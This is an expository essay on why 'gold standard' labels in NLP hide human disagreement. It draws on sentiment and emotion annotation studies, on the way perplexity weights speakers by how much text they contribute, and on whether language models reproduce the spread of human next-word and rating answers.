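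In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) discuss a Treebank sentence with a score of 0.61, in which a viewer leaves a film "with mixed emotions", disapproving of the main character but understanding her a little. "A smart, steamy mix of road movie, coming-of-age story and political satire" is plain praise but scores only slightly higher, at 0.67. The first score may conceal a split between annotators, as Sampath and colleagues suspect, but three people who each found the sentence slightly positive would also have produced it. The copy of the Treebank on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, gives only one score per phrase, so readers can't tell from it which happened. Stanford NLP's *Deeply Moving* page offers the raw counts as a separate download.

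Three raters are also too few for a precise average. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.72, which we can take as the variance of ratings for a single phrase. The standard deviation is then about 3.1 slider positions, and the mean of three ratings has a standard error of 1.8 positions, or 0.075 on the scale from 0 to 1. If a very large group would give a sentence an average of 0.55, three raters have about a one-in-four chance of averaging above 0.6, which would label the sentence positive. The chance is probably higher for full sentences, because the average variance includes words like "the", which nobody finds positive or negative.

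Averaging causes the same problem in a more recent dataset. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) had annotators rate how sentences portray people and groups, for instance as trustworthy or competent. It reports that averaging the scores before sorting them into seven bins produced more neutral labels and fewer extreme ones. All the annotators chose the same detailed label for just 3% of the items.

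### Different thresholds or different readings?

Two annotators can understand a comment in the same way and still label it differently because they use different thresholds. If both would place it at 4 on a private scale from −10 to 10, but one calls everything above 2 positive and the other only scores above 5, the first will answer "positive" and the second "neutral". Annotators can also differ in their reading of the comment, as when one takes it as a joke and places it at 6 while the other takes it as an insult and places it at −6.

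Different thresholds alone cannot make one person label a text "positive" and another label it "negative". When annotators differ only in their thresholds, the more lenient one agrees with nearly all of the stricter one's positive labels, but not the other way round. Checking for this pattern requires each annotator's own labels.

Lindén, Jauhiainen and Hardwick (2020), in *FinnSentiment*, published such labels for 27,000 sentences from the Finnish discussion site Suomi24. The same three students of language technology labeled every sentence, without seeing the rest of the discussion:

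| Annotator | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0% | 59.0% | 24.1% |
| B | 12.1% | 68.4% | 19.5% |
| C | 7.8% | 85.0% | 7.1% |

A and C seem to differ mostly in threshold. A agreed with 88% of C's positive labels, while C agreed with only 41% of A's and called nearly all the others neutral. A company that used A's labels to measure the mood of the site would find more than three times as many negative comments as one that used C's.

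An annotator's threshold can also change during a job. The three annotators did much of the work close to the deadline, and all of them labelled more sentences neutral towards the end. Their agreement rose over the same period. Lindén and colleagues suggest they may have become more proficient, but annotators who all choose "neutral" more often will also agree more often.

Each pair of annotators gave opposite labels to between 0.7% and 1.4% of the sentences. This understates how often readings differ, because two people can only give opposite labels if neither chooses "neutral". Among the sentences that neither annotator labelled "neutral", 5% to 6% received opposite labels.

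When B and another annotator gave a sentence opposite labels, B usually chose the negative one. B called 189 sentences negative that C called positive, while the reverse happened only 7 times. Between B and A, the counts were 304 and 64 respectively. Random slips would have split more evenly, so B probably read some kinds of sentence more negatively, though this is unconfirmed because B never labeled the same sentence twice.

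Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, found much the same thing in Nepali. Two annotators independently labeled 5,614 sentences from politicians' and journalists' tweets on a five-point scale. Among the sentences that neither marked "don't know", they chose the same point for only 49.5%. But 95.6% of their answers were at most one step apart, and for only 2.4% did one annotator choose a positive label and the other a negative one. One annotator called 45.0% of the sentences neutral and the other 29.5%. Working from the published counts, we again find opposite labels for about 5% of the sentences that neither annotator called neutral.

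So most disagreement about sentiment in these two datasets concerns whether a text is positive or negative enough to be labelled that way. Some of it may still come from readers understanding the text differently, since a reader who misses a compliment will say "neutral", just as a reader with a high threshold for "positive" will.

### What people see when they disagree

Sampath and colleagues had five people watch each of 500 clips from video film reviews and name the emotions the speaker expressed. The viewers agreed only moderately when asked for the single emotion most present (a kappa of 0.41), but agreed more when asked for every emotion present (0.71). Much of the disagreement therefore came from having to choose one emotion.

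In a follow-up with 60 clips, viewers highlighted the words that had led to their choice. One reviewer said that a film's action scenes were "a lot better" than the "incoherent impossible to follow slop" of a typical Michael Bay film. Two viewers chose happiness and highlighted the praise, while two who chose anger and one who chose disgust highlighted the insult. The viewers probably understood the sentence the same way but differed over which half mattered more. For similar emotions, such as anger and disgust, people often highlighted the same words, so attention to different words doesn't explain every disagreement.

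Sentences with both a positive and a negative side also divided the Finnish annotators. One commenter wrote that an interview had gone really well but they didn't expect to get in, because they had not attended upper secondary school. Annotator A labelled this positive, B negative and C neutral. In total, 252 sentences received all three labels, and Lindén and colleagues made them neutral in the gold standard.

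Their dataset also includes a second gold standard, made from the same answers. They counted each positive label as 1, each neutral label as 0 and each negative label as −1, then converted the sum of the three numbers to a scale from 1 to 5. If one annotator says "positive" and two say "neutral", the majority label is neutral, but the sum is 1, which puts the sentence on the positive side of the scale. The two standards disagree in this way on 5,630 sentences, about a fifth of the dataset, in which only one annotator saw any sentiment. A model that always predicted the majority label would be wrong about all of them under the second standard.

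### Dropping the complicated cases

Many teams avoid the problem by removing the items on which annotators disagree. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, found that one team had discarded 26.5% of the tweets in its dataset for this reason. Most researchers who used another dataset, about a 2008 US presidential debate, left out 33.6% of it. A third team kept every tweet and averaged the labels when fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues object that this method would label a tweet neutral if two annotators chose "strongly negative", two chose "strongly positive" and one chose "neutral".

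They collected five labels for each of 7,026 tweets. All five annotators agreed on 34.4% of the tweets, four agreed on 29.7%, and three on 28.0%. The remaining 7.9% had no majority. The researchers then trained a simple classifier and tested it separately on tweets with different levels of agreement. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that it finds) and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.80 on the unanimous tweets, 0.68 where four annotators agreed, and 0.53 where only three did. Anyone who tested only on the unanimous tweets would have reported a much higher score for the same classifier.

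Kenyon-Dean and colleagues conclude that the disagreement can't be attributed to human error, but the classifier's lower scores on disputed tweets don't show this on their own. Suppose each annotator picks the right one of two equally common labels 80% of the time, and all disagreement is error. When the vote is three to two, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would score 80% on those tweets. With a unanimous vote, it would score 99.9%. Wrong majority labels can't explain the whole drop, because a four-to-one vote would still be right 98% of the time, yet the real classifier scored 12 points lower on those tweets than on unanimous ones. The disputed tweets must also have been harder, but hard texts can cause both mistakes and legitimate disagreement.

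Their practical argument is stronger. New tweets come with no record of which ones people would dispute, so a program has to deal with them all. Discarding disputed tweets would also leave a test with a smaller share of tweets that express feeling. Plain statements without sentiment made up 78% of the unanimous tweets but only 50% of those with a bare majority.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues let annotators mark difficult cases themselves with a fourth label, "complicated", for sentiment that was mixed or ambiguous. Few people used it, and a majority chose it for only 62 tweets. The only tweet that all five annotators called complicated was about a phone that was "so big and hard to use but I still like it". When the researchers included complicated tweets in the entry test, good annotators protested. People can recognise a text that openly expresses two feelings, but each reader may notice only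 one meaning of an ambiguous text.

Baral and colleagues also removed disputed sentences, but they report how many and acknowledge that this made their test easier. They dropped 1,704 sentences on which the two annotators differed in polarity, including those that only one of them found neutral. The best small model trained for the task and Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model, each matched the agreed polarity on 89.1% of the remaining test sentences. On a dropped sentence, no answer can match both annotators, so a model's average agreement with them is at most 50%. Even if the 89.1% held for all the agreed sentences, a model's average agreement with the annotators over the whole collection would be at most about 76%.

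When the annotators differed only in strength, for instance between "positive" and "strongly positive", Baral and colleagues kept the sentence and accepted either answer. This removes the penalty for an arbitrary threshold within one side of the scale, but the test largely omits the border with neutral, where most of the disagreement lay.

### Asking the person who wrote it

Agreement among readers doesn't guarantee that they are right about the writer. All three Finnish annotators gave the label "negative" to a comment that called someone a "loud chauvinist orc" and ended with a winking face. All three also gave the label "positive" to "I want to be that happy girl I haven't been for a long time", followed by a sad face. Lindén and colleagues suggest that their classifier, which gave a different label both times, may have been right, but nobody had asked the commenters what they meant.

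In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 Americans submit 729 of their own social media posts from the past year and tick every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then ticked the emotions they thought the author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 did the same task. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of three people and among the five models.

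One author introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley face and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Suppose a reader had ticked excitement and joy. One of the reader's two emotions is right, so precision is 1/2, and the reader found one of the author's three, so recall is 1/3. F1 is then

2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.40

The real scores, averaged over the emotions, were no better than this:

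| Who read the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The long list of emotions explains part of the gap, since nobody can be sure whether a writer would tick "joy" or "excitement". Li and colleagues therefore merged the list into seven broad groups, which raised F1 to 0.47 for similar readers, 0.45 for different readers and 0.54 for the models. Readers still made many mistakes, but they mostly confused positive emotions with other positive ones and negative with negative, so they would presumably have done better if they had only had to choose between positive and negative.

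Voting lowers the human scores too. If only one of three readers ticks "optimism", the vote removes it, even if the author also ticked it. The models agreed with each other more often than people did, so voting removed fewer of the emotions they ticked. They also ticked more emotions to begin with. Their precision was no higher than that of the similar readers, and their advantage came from recall. The models' higher scores may therefore partly reflect a lower threshold for ticking a box rather than a better understanding of the authors, although the models also did better on kappa.

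Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did only slightly better than readers who differed. When Li and colleagues scored each reader separately, without a vote, similar readers had an average F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar readers 0.28, a statistically significant difference. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made even less difference in practice.

People misread many of the posts. In those they got right, authors tended to name the feeling or use a phrase such as "thank you". Many of the worst misreadings involved posts without such words, or Reddit replies that made little sense without the conversation around them. Some authors had also ticked "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

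An author's answer can be wrong too. Two of the researchers judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels had no reasonable connection to the text. They kept these labels because an outsider can't tell whether the author was careless or really had that feeling. The authors also gave their labels up to a year after writing, and they were asked which emotions the post expressed, not how they had felt at the time. Their answers are therefore closer to readings of their own posts than to a direct record of their feelings. Some authors might also have answered differently on another day.

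### Speakers and observers

The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) has about 7,000 responses rated by both their writers and other people, though only for sarcasm. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how online participants, called "speakers", read short descriptions of a situation with an imaginary partner and wrote what they would say. The speakers rated their own responses from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic), and four to six observers rated each response on the same scale. In one item, a person called Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". People differed slightly even over this plain greeting, with four ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 3.

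With ratings like these, a researcher can choose what a model should predict. Suppose a speaker rates a response 6, and four observers rate it 1, 1, 2 and 5. The observers' mean, used here as the typical reader's response, is 2.25. A model that predicts 2 is off by 0.25 points for the typical reader, 4 for the speaker and 3 for the last observer. If the dataset contained only the observers' average, the model would look accurate.

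Averaging readers' labels gives the right reference for predicting the typical reader's response, but it removes what a model of one reader's response is supposed to predict. The writer's state is the target that best fits the old measurement equation, because there is a fact about what the writer meant, and readers can be wrong about it. But even a large group of readers will probably miss a joke if none of them can see the earlier conversation.

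## Whose language does a perplexity score measure?

The third form of gold standard is the held-out corpus, which needs no ratings or labels. A language model has to predict each word of the text, and the correct answer is the word the writer chose. Each word has one author and no annotators to disagree about it, but the corpus usually contains many people's writing, and a perplexity score averages over all of it to produce one number.

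### From one word to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text is "I took the bus", each word is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.05. A word's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words have high surprisal. Here the four values are 2.30, 3.91, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average is 2.53. Researchers call this average the loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

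perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token) = exp(2.53) ≈ 12.6

The model predicted these words about as well as if it had divided its probability equally among 12.6 tokens each time. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

### Nine hundred tokens against a hundred

Now take a test corpus of 1,000 tokens, of which speaker A wrote 900 and speaker B wrote 100, and compare two models on it:

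| | Model 1: loss | Perplexity | Model 2: loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A (900 tokens) | 3.00 | 20.1 | 2.95 | 19.1 |
| Speaker B (100 tokens) | 4.00 | 54.6 | 4.30 | 73.7 |
| Whole corpus | 3.10 | 22.2 | 3.085 | 21.9 |
| Both speakers counted equally | 3.50 | 33.1 | 3.625 | 37.5 |

By corpus perplexity, model 2 is slightly better. It is also much worse for speaker B, and if the two speakers count equally, model 1 wins easily. The reason is that the loss on a corpus is a weighted average of the losses on its speakers:

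corpus loss = sum over speakers of (speaker's tokens / all tokens) × (loss on that speaker)

Model 2 improves on model 1 by 0.05 for A but falls short of it by 0.30 for B. These differences cancel out when B supplies one seventh of the tokens, so model 2 has the better corpus score only when B's share is smaller than that.

Real corpora can be just as lopsided. *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (Huang, Murakami and Grieve, 2025) uses film reviews by 62 people. In its data, 200 reviews by one person total 173,509 tokens, while 200 by another total 20,849. In a test corpus made from these reviews, the first person would count more than eight times as much as the second.

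A majority vote counts each annotator once, but a perplexity score averaged over tokens weights people by how much they wrote and how much of it the developers happened to collect. The choice of corpus therefore sets the weights. Weighting by tokens makes sense for some purposes. A company that wants to predict the next token typed on its website, for example, should give the most weight to whoever types most. But to find out how well a model works for the people who use the website, the company needs an average that counts each person equally, which requires a record of who wrote what.

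### A corpus always belongs to somebody

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language. They define a variety as a population of texts identified by the social background of the people who produce them (dialect), the situation in which they produce them (register) and the period. Varieties contain smaller varieties, as English includes British English, which includes regional dialects. The narrowest dialect is an idiolect, the language of one person.

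Grieve and colleagues argue that any collection of texts represents some variety of language, even if nobody chose that variety. Their example is a few emails and conversations collected in Great Britain, which represent British English, "just not very well". They complain that developers describe the language in their training data only in very general terms, if at all.

Their argument is mainly about training data, but it applies equally to test data. A perplexity score measures how well the variety a model learned from matches the variety in the test corpus. Grieve and colleagues expect models to predict a group's language less accurately if the training data contain little of it. If developers then test on a random part of the same collection, held out from training, that group will also supply few of the test tokens. The model will predict the group's language badly, but the score will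 hardly show it, as happened with speaker B.

### Do speakers differ enough to matter?

If everyone wrote and spoke alike, the weights would make no difference. Verbmobil, a German project of the 1990s to translate spoken conversations about arranging meetings, provided an early test of this. *Architectural Considerations for Conversational Systems*, by Görz, Spilker and colleagues, describes how researchers tagged every word in the project's dialogues with its part of speech, then used a chi-square test to compare each speaker's part-of-speech frequencies with the overall frequencies. At a significance level of 0.01, the test rejected 23.6% of the speakers as atypical. If everyone had used the parts of speech at the same rates, it should have rejected about 1%.

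This doesn't mean that 23.6% of people have unusual syntax, because a chi-square test can detect smaller departures in people who talk more. A talkative speaker might fail the test while a quiet one with more unusual syntax passes. The test also treats words as independent, even though "the", for example, usually leads to a noun.

Görz and colleagues also measured how accounting for these differences affected perplexity. A model trained only on typical speakers did slightly worse on such speakers than a model trained on everyone, probably because it had less data. But perplexity on test data fell when the researchers grouped speakers in whatever way lowered perplexity most and adapted a model to each group. Adapting only the part-of-speech sequences reduced it by 1.9% or 6.5%, depending on the model, and adapting the choice of words as well reduced it by 10%.

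Far larger collections of text later allowed researchers to study individuals. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (Zhu and Jurgens, 2021) used Amazon reviews by 128,945 people and Reddit posts by 55,368. Zhu and Jurgens trained a neural network to turn texts by the same person into similar vectors, then tested it on people who were not in its training data. Although no review was longer than 100 tokens, the network correctly predicted whether two texts had the same author for 82.9% of the pairs of reviews, compared with 73.0% of the pairs of Reddit posts and the 50% expected from guessing.

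They also measured how consistent and distinctive people's styles were. The average similarity between a person's texts and the centre of those texts was about 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for texts chosen at random. The average user's style differed from that of 80% of the others. In the Amazon test set of 64,248 people, the network therefore could not distinguish the average user's style from that of nearly 13,000 others, given one review from each person. Some of that overlap must come from the network's errors, since it misjudged 17% of pairs.

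Zhu and Jurgens's network identified people mostly by their choice of words. When they shuffled the words of each Amazon review and retrained the network, its F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.78. The score was still about 0.79 when they hid either all the content words or all the function words, such as "the" and "of".

### A model for each author

Perplexity can identify a writer. Huang and colleagues further trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each author's texts. They then attributed each text of unknown authorship to the author whose copy gave it the lowest perplexity. Across four datasets of blogs, news articles and film reviews, the method was right 88.1% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% for guessing. But among 50 bloggers, accuracy ranged from 39% for one to 99.5% for another.

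Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate model from scratch on about 643,000 tokens by each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They stopped training each model when its loss reached 3.0, so that all the models fitted their own authors about equally well, and then tested the models on held-out books. In all ten repetitions, each author's books had the lowest loss under that author's own model.

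Stropkay and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the text hidden. Models trained on content words alone reliably learned the author's patterns for six of the eight novelists, those trained on function words alone did so for five, and those trained on only the sequence of parts of speech did so for three. Grammatical habits of the kind that Verbmobil measured therefore seem to be less distinctive than vocabulary. Eight famous novelists are an easy test, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the method might not work as well with more authors or across genres.

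Such high accuracy does not require large differences between people. Suppose that on a blogger's posts, the blogger's own model has a loss only 0.05 per token lower than another blogger's model, which is a 5% reduction in perplexity. Over a post of 122 tokens, the average length in the blog dataset, this adds up to 6.1, which makes the post e^6.1, or about 450, times as probable under the blogger's own model. Over a whole novel, the ratio would be far larger. When Huang and colleagues compared two bloggers' models word by word, most words had nearly the same surprisal under both, but a few, such as "refuses" and "painfully", had lower surprisal under the true author's model.

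### One speaker at rallies and in interviews

Colla, Delsanto and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Coherence Markers*, hoped to use perplexity to help diagnose dementia, and first checked whether it was stable for healthy speakers. For the check on a single person, they used transcripts of five interviews and five campaign rallies by Donald Trump. They scored these with GPT-2, both as it was and after training it further on his rallies or his interviews, always leaving out the transcript they were about to test. These are the average perplexities after 20 passes through the training transcripts:

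| Extra training | Tested on rallies | Tested on interviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.2 |
| Rallies | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Interviews | 18.2 | 16.8 |

Trump's perplexity scores were quite stable when the model and the kind of speech stayed the same, with a standard deviation between 3% and 9% of the mean. But without extra training, his rallies were harder to predict than his interviews, and with extra training, each kind of speech was easiest to predict with the model trained on that kind. A score therefore depends on the model and the kind of speech as well as the person, and data from one politician can't show how stable other people's scores are.

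The table could also exaggerate how personal his language is. Training on his other rallies cut the perplexity of a rally by 44%, but much of that gain may come from learning how campaign speeches and their transcripts usually look. Separating this effect from that of his own language would take a comparison with a model trained on another politician's rallies.

In a second check, Colla and colleagues trained a model on each of eight politicians and scored every politician's speeches with the models of the other seven. The scores were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. So some politicians were harder to predict than others, whichever of these models was used. Consistency was lowest after the most training, when the models were most specialised.

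These losses behave like the ratings in the earlier equation, with texts as the items and models as the annotators. Some texts have a high loss under every model, and some models have a low loss on every text. The remaining part, which corresponds to c, is how well a particular model suits a particular person's language. Authorship tests isolate this part by comparing several models on the same text, whereas a corpus perplexity combines it with the effects of the text and the model.

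### Social class on television

The same problem can affect whole groups of speakers. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) used 95,000 utterances from 19 films and television shows to test whether perplexity varies with social class. They chose scripted speech because data on real people's class are sensitive and hard to obtain. They classified each film or show by the class, race and region of its main characters, then calculated the perplexity of each sentence under Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, three models from 2023.

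They conclude that lower class goes with higher perplexity. For American shows about Black characters, the mean was 329 for the lower class and 260 for the middle and upper classes. For shows about white characters, the pattern is less clear:

| Class of the white characters | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Lower | 275 |
| Lower and middle | 343 |
| Middle | 229 |
| Middle and upper | 206 |
| Upper | 302 |

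Scores were worse for the upper class than for the lower class. One explanation is that the labels apply to whole shows. The only American show in the white upper-class category is *Arrested Development*, and the only one in the middle-class category is *Big Little Lies*. Comparing these classes therefore also means comparing a comedy with a drama that has different writers, plots and jokes.

The means are also sensitive to outliers because the researchers averaged the perplexities of individual sentences. For lower-class characters, the mean under Mistral was 295 and the standard deviation was 690, so a few very unpredictable sentences had a large effect. If two sentences have losses of 3 and 7, their perplexities are 20 and 1,097, which average 558. Averaging the losses before taking the exponential gives 148.

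Such gaps, if they exist for real speakers, matter because perplexity may affect how well a system works for them. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models perform tasks better when the prompt has lower perplexity. But even if classes clearly differed, applying that difference to a particular speaker would repeat the ecological fallacy.

### What a personal model gains

Another way to find out how much individual habits matter is to adapt a model to one person and see how much better it predicts that person's text. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) gave each user a separate set of word vectors. Their best model combined these with general ones and lowered perplexity by 4.7%. This reduces loss by about 0.05 per token, the same as in the example of the two bloggers. The gain is small for predicting the next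 word, but a difference of that size could easily be enough to recognise the writer of a long text.

King and Cook (2020), in *Evaluating Approaches to Personalizing Language Models*, found that adapting a model to a person's own writing worked better than adapting it to their demographic group. This fits the results for toxicity labels, where demographic information added nothing once a model had learned from an annotator's own answers. Many people have written too little to train on, so Welch and colleagues (2022) proposed borrowing text from existing users whose language is similar to the new user's.

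A personal model's advantage reflects what a person writes about as well as their idiolect. If someone writes about gardening every day, their model will predict "mulch" well, but so would the model of any other keen gardener. This makes no difference for a phone keyboard, because the right word appears either way, but it matters a great deal for a claim about how people's language differs, because a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference in idiolect.

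Even perfect personalisation would leave perplexity above 1. Someone who wrote "I took the bus" could have written "I took the train" in the same situation, so a perfect model of that person would have to give both words some probability. The corpus contains only the word the person chose on that occasion, just as most rating datasets contain only one answer from each annotator per item. To learn how much people's next words vary, researchers have to ask many people to continue the same text.

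### When the score changes and the speaker does not

Differences in topic are the hardest to rule out. Huang and colleagues found that nouns carried more information about authorship than function words did, perhaps because people have favourite subjects. But their method was most accurate, at 99.5%, on film reviews, where everyone writes about the same general topic and the same person rarely reviews a film twice. Some reviewers may still prefer horror films and others musicals. Zhu and Jurgens took half of their Amazon pairs from different product categories. The hard cases for their network were two reviews by one person in different categories, or by two people in the same category, so it must have relied on topic to some extent.

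Two of the novelists Stropkay and colleagues studied, L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote books set in Oz, which partly controls for setting. The models still distinguished the two, and they correctly assigned one non-Oz book by each author, so they had learned more than the characters' names.

Text length alone can create a difference in perplexity. A model has little context at the start of a text, so the first tokens tend to have high surprisal. If the first 20 tokens of any message have an average surprisal of 5 and all later ones an average of 3, a message of 40 tokens has a loss of 4.0 and a perplexity of 54.6, while one of 400 tokens has a loss of 3.1 and a perplexity of 22.2. In the example of the two speakers, model 1's perplexity of 54.6 on speaker B might therefore reflect only that B writes short messages. A fair comparison requires cutting the speakers' texts to the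 same length or giving the model the same amount of context for every token it predicts.

Tokenisation, the way a program divides text into tokens, changes the score as well. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, the average surprisal per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. If a text has a total surprisal of 400 and one model's tokeniser divides it into 100 tokens, the loss is 4.0 and the perplexity 54.6. If another model gives the text the same probability but divides it into 125 tokens, the loss is 3.2 and the perplexity 24.5. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of words or characters instead removes this artefact.

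A tokeniser can also erase what is individual about someone's writing. In a separate experiment, Zhu and Jurgens trained small networks that differed only in their tokenisers. The networks recognised authors with 73.1% accuracy when the tokeniser distinguished spellings such as "Cat", "CAT" and "caaats", and with between 67% and 68% accuracy when they used the others. Stropkay and colleagues converted all their text to lower case before taking measurements, and Cercas Curry and colleagues also removed numbers and punctuation. These steps make texts from different sources easier to compare, but they hide some of the habits by which people differ.

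### After an AI has rewritten it

All of this assumes that the words in a corpus are the speaker's own. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and oral histories, then measured 13 features of style in the originals and the rewrites. The prompts asked the models to improve the story, improve it while preserving the author's voice, or just rewrite it.

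All three models changed all 13 features in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, function words and first-person pronouns, but longer words, a more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation. Asking a model to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller on average but did not reverse them. The stories also became more alike. When van Nuenen tried to match rewrites to the original stories by style, the success rate was 14.3% for GPT-5.4 and close to chance for the other two.

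Such rewriting probably lowers perplexity. Huang and colleagues note that text written by language models generally has a lower perplexity than text written by people, and some detectors of AI-written text rely on this difference. Rewritten stories might not follow this pattern, because longer words and a more varied vocabulary tend to make text harder to predict. But if perplexity falls, a team that builds its next test corpus from posts that people have polished with AI will see its scores improve, even if its model is no better at predicting what those people write themselves.

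## Do language models reproduce the variation found among people?

If five people rate a sentence 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their mean is 3. A language model that answers 3 every time matches the mean but reproduces none of the disagreement. This matters when a model replaces annotators or survey participants. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites replications of earlier studies in which the standard deviation of the answers was 44.8% lower for GPT-4 than for the original participants, and 51.8% lower for Claude.

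People's answers vary because individuals are inconsistent and differ from one another. A model's answers vary because a program picks each one at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Running one model 20 times is therefore not the same as asking 20 people, even if both sets of answers have the same standard deviation.

Suppose half of a town's residents call their evening meal "dinner", the other half call it "tea", and nobody uses both words. A model that picks each word with a probability of one half reproduces the town's word frequencies. But if it completes two sentences about the evening meal, it will use both words half the time, which no resident would do. To notice this, a researcher needs several answers from each of several speakers.

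### Forty people continue the same text

Much of the evidence on next-word prediction comes from the Provo Corpus, which Luke and Christianson published in 2018. It contains 55 English passages from news, science writing and fiction, each about 50 words long. Participants read the beginning of a passage, called a context, and supplied the next word. The 478 participants covered 2,687 contexts, each of which received about 40 answers. Each person gave roughly 225 answers on average but only one per context, so researchers can't use the data to separate a person's inconsistency from differences between people.

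Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared these answers with words drawn from three language models. For each context, they drew 1,000 words from GPT-2 and 40 each from ChatGPT and BLOOM, which is far larger than GPT-2. They then calculated each word's share of the model's answers and of the people's answers, and measured the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. This distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model and the people have no word in common.

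The average distance from people's answers was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Asking ChatGPT for a list of 40 words raised its distance to 0.82. When Ilia and Aziz split the people's own answers into two halves, the distance between the halves was 0.42. To make GPT-2's distances look like the human ones, they had to replace its answers with people's in about 60% of the contexts. The trends were similar when they grouped words by part of speech or by meaning, so the models were not simply choosing different synonyms.

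GPT-2 was worst at reproducing people's answers in contexts that they continued in many different ways, and a test against a single reference hid this. Researchers often test a model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence in its top answer matches how often that answer is right. When Ilia and Aziz used the passage's actual next word as the right answer, GPT-2 had a calibration error of 0.02 and the participants' answers had an error of 0.14, so GPT-2 looked better calibrated than the participants even though it had failed to reproduce their answers.

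Ilia and Aziz suspected that models lack practice, because most contexts in ordinary text occur only once, with one continuation. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by training two models on the Provo answers and holding back whole passages for the test. For GPT-2, they replaced the usual training target, a single next word, with everybody's answers:

loss = − sum over words of (share of people who gave the word) × log(model's probability for the word)

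This is the model's surprisal averaged over all the people who answered. For Mistral-7B, a larger model that its developers had trained to follow instructions, each person's answer became a separate training example. These are the average distances from people's answers on the test passages:

| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The original passages | 0.612 | 0.805 |
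| The most common answer to each context | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| Everybody's answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| *One half of the people against the other* | *0.443* | *0.443* |

Training on everyone's answers closed about 35% of the gap between GPT-2 and the human figure, and about 85% of the gap for Mistral. Training on the original passages hardly helped, so unfamiliar texts did not cause the gap. But GPT-2 gained almost as much from the most common answers alone, which contain no information about how much people vary, and only Mistral learned much from the minority answers.

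The human figure also makes the models look slightly better than they are, because it comes from comparing about 20 answers with another 20, and small samples differ more by chance. If ten words are equally popular, the average distance between two random sets of answers is about 0.37 for sets of 20 and about 0.26 for sets of 40. Groot and colleagues compared 40 answers from each model with about 40 from people, so a model that matched people's variation perfectly would have scored below 0.443.

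The training also made Mistral worse at factual questions with one right answer, although GPT-2, which was poor at them to begin with, improved a little. A model that has learned to vary its answers may also vary them on questions where people would all agree.

### Too varied or too uniform?

A large distance can mean that a model's answers are either too varied or too uniform. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that answers were too varied in Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human answers. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". Larger Pythia models matched people's answers better than smaller ones. But when three quarters of the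 participants gave the same word, the best model typically gave it a probability of only about 0.25.

Pythia and GPT-2 are base models, trained only to predict text. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow requests and give helpful answers. These models tend to err in the opposite direction.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers asked 108 people to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". If even Mike can bake a cake, he is probably not a very good baker, but if only Mike can, he must be a good one. They gave the same 60 sentences to Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, using four layouts of the rating scale and running every prompt 20 times, for a total of 4,800 answers.

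People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model's ratings averaged 1.41 and 5.00, so it made the same distinction as people but exaggerated it. All 2,400 of its ratings for the "only" sentences were 5, and its ratings for the "even" sentences also varied much less than people's.

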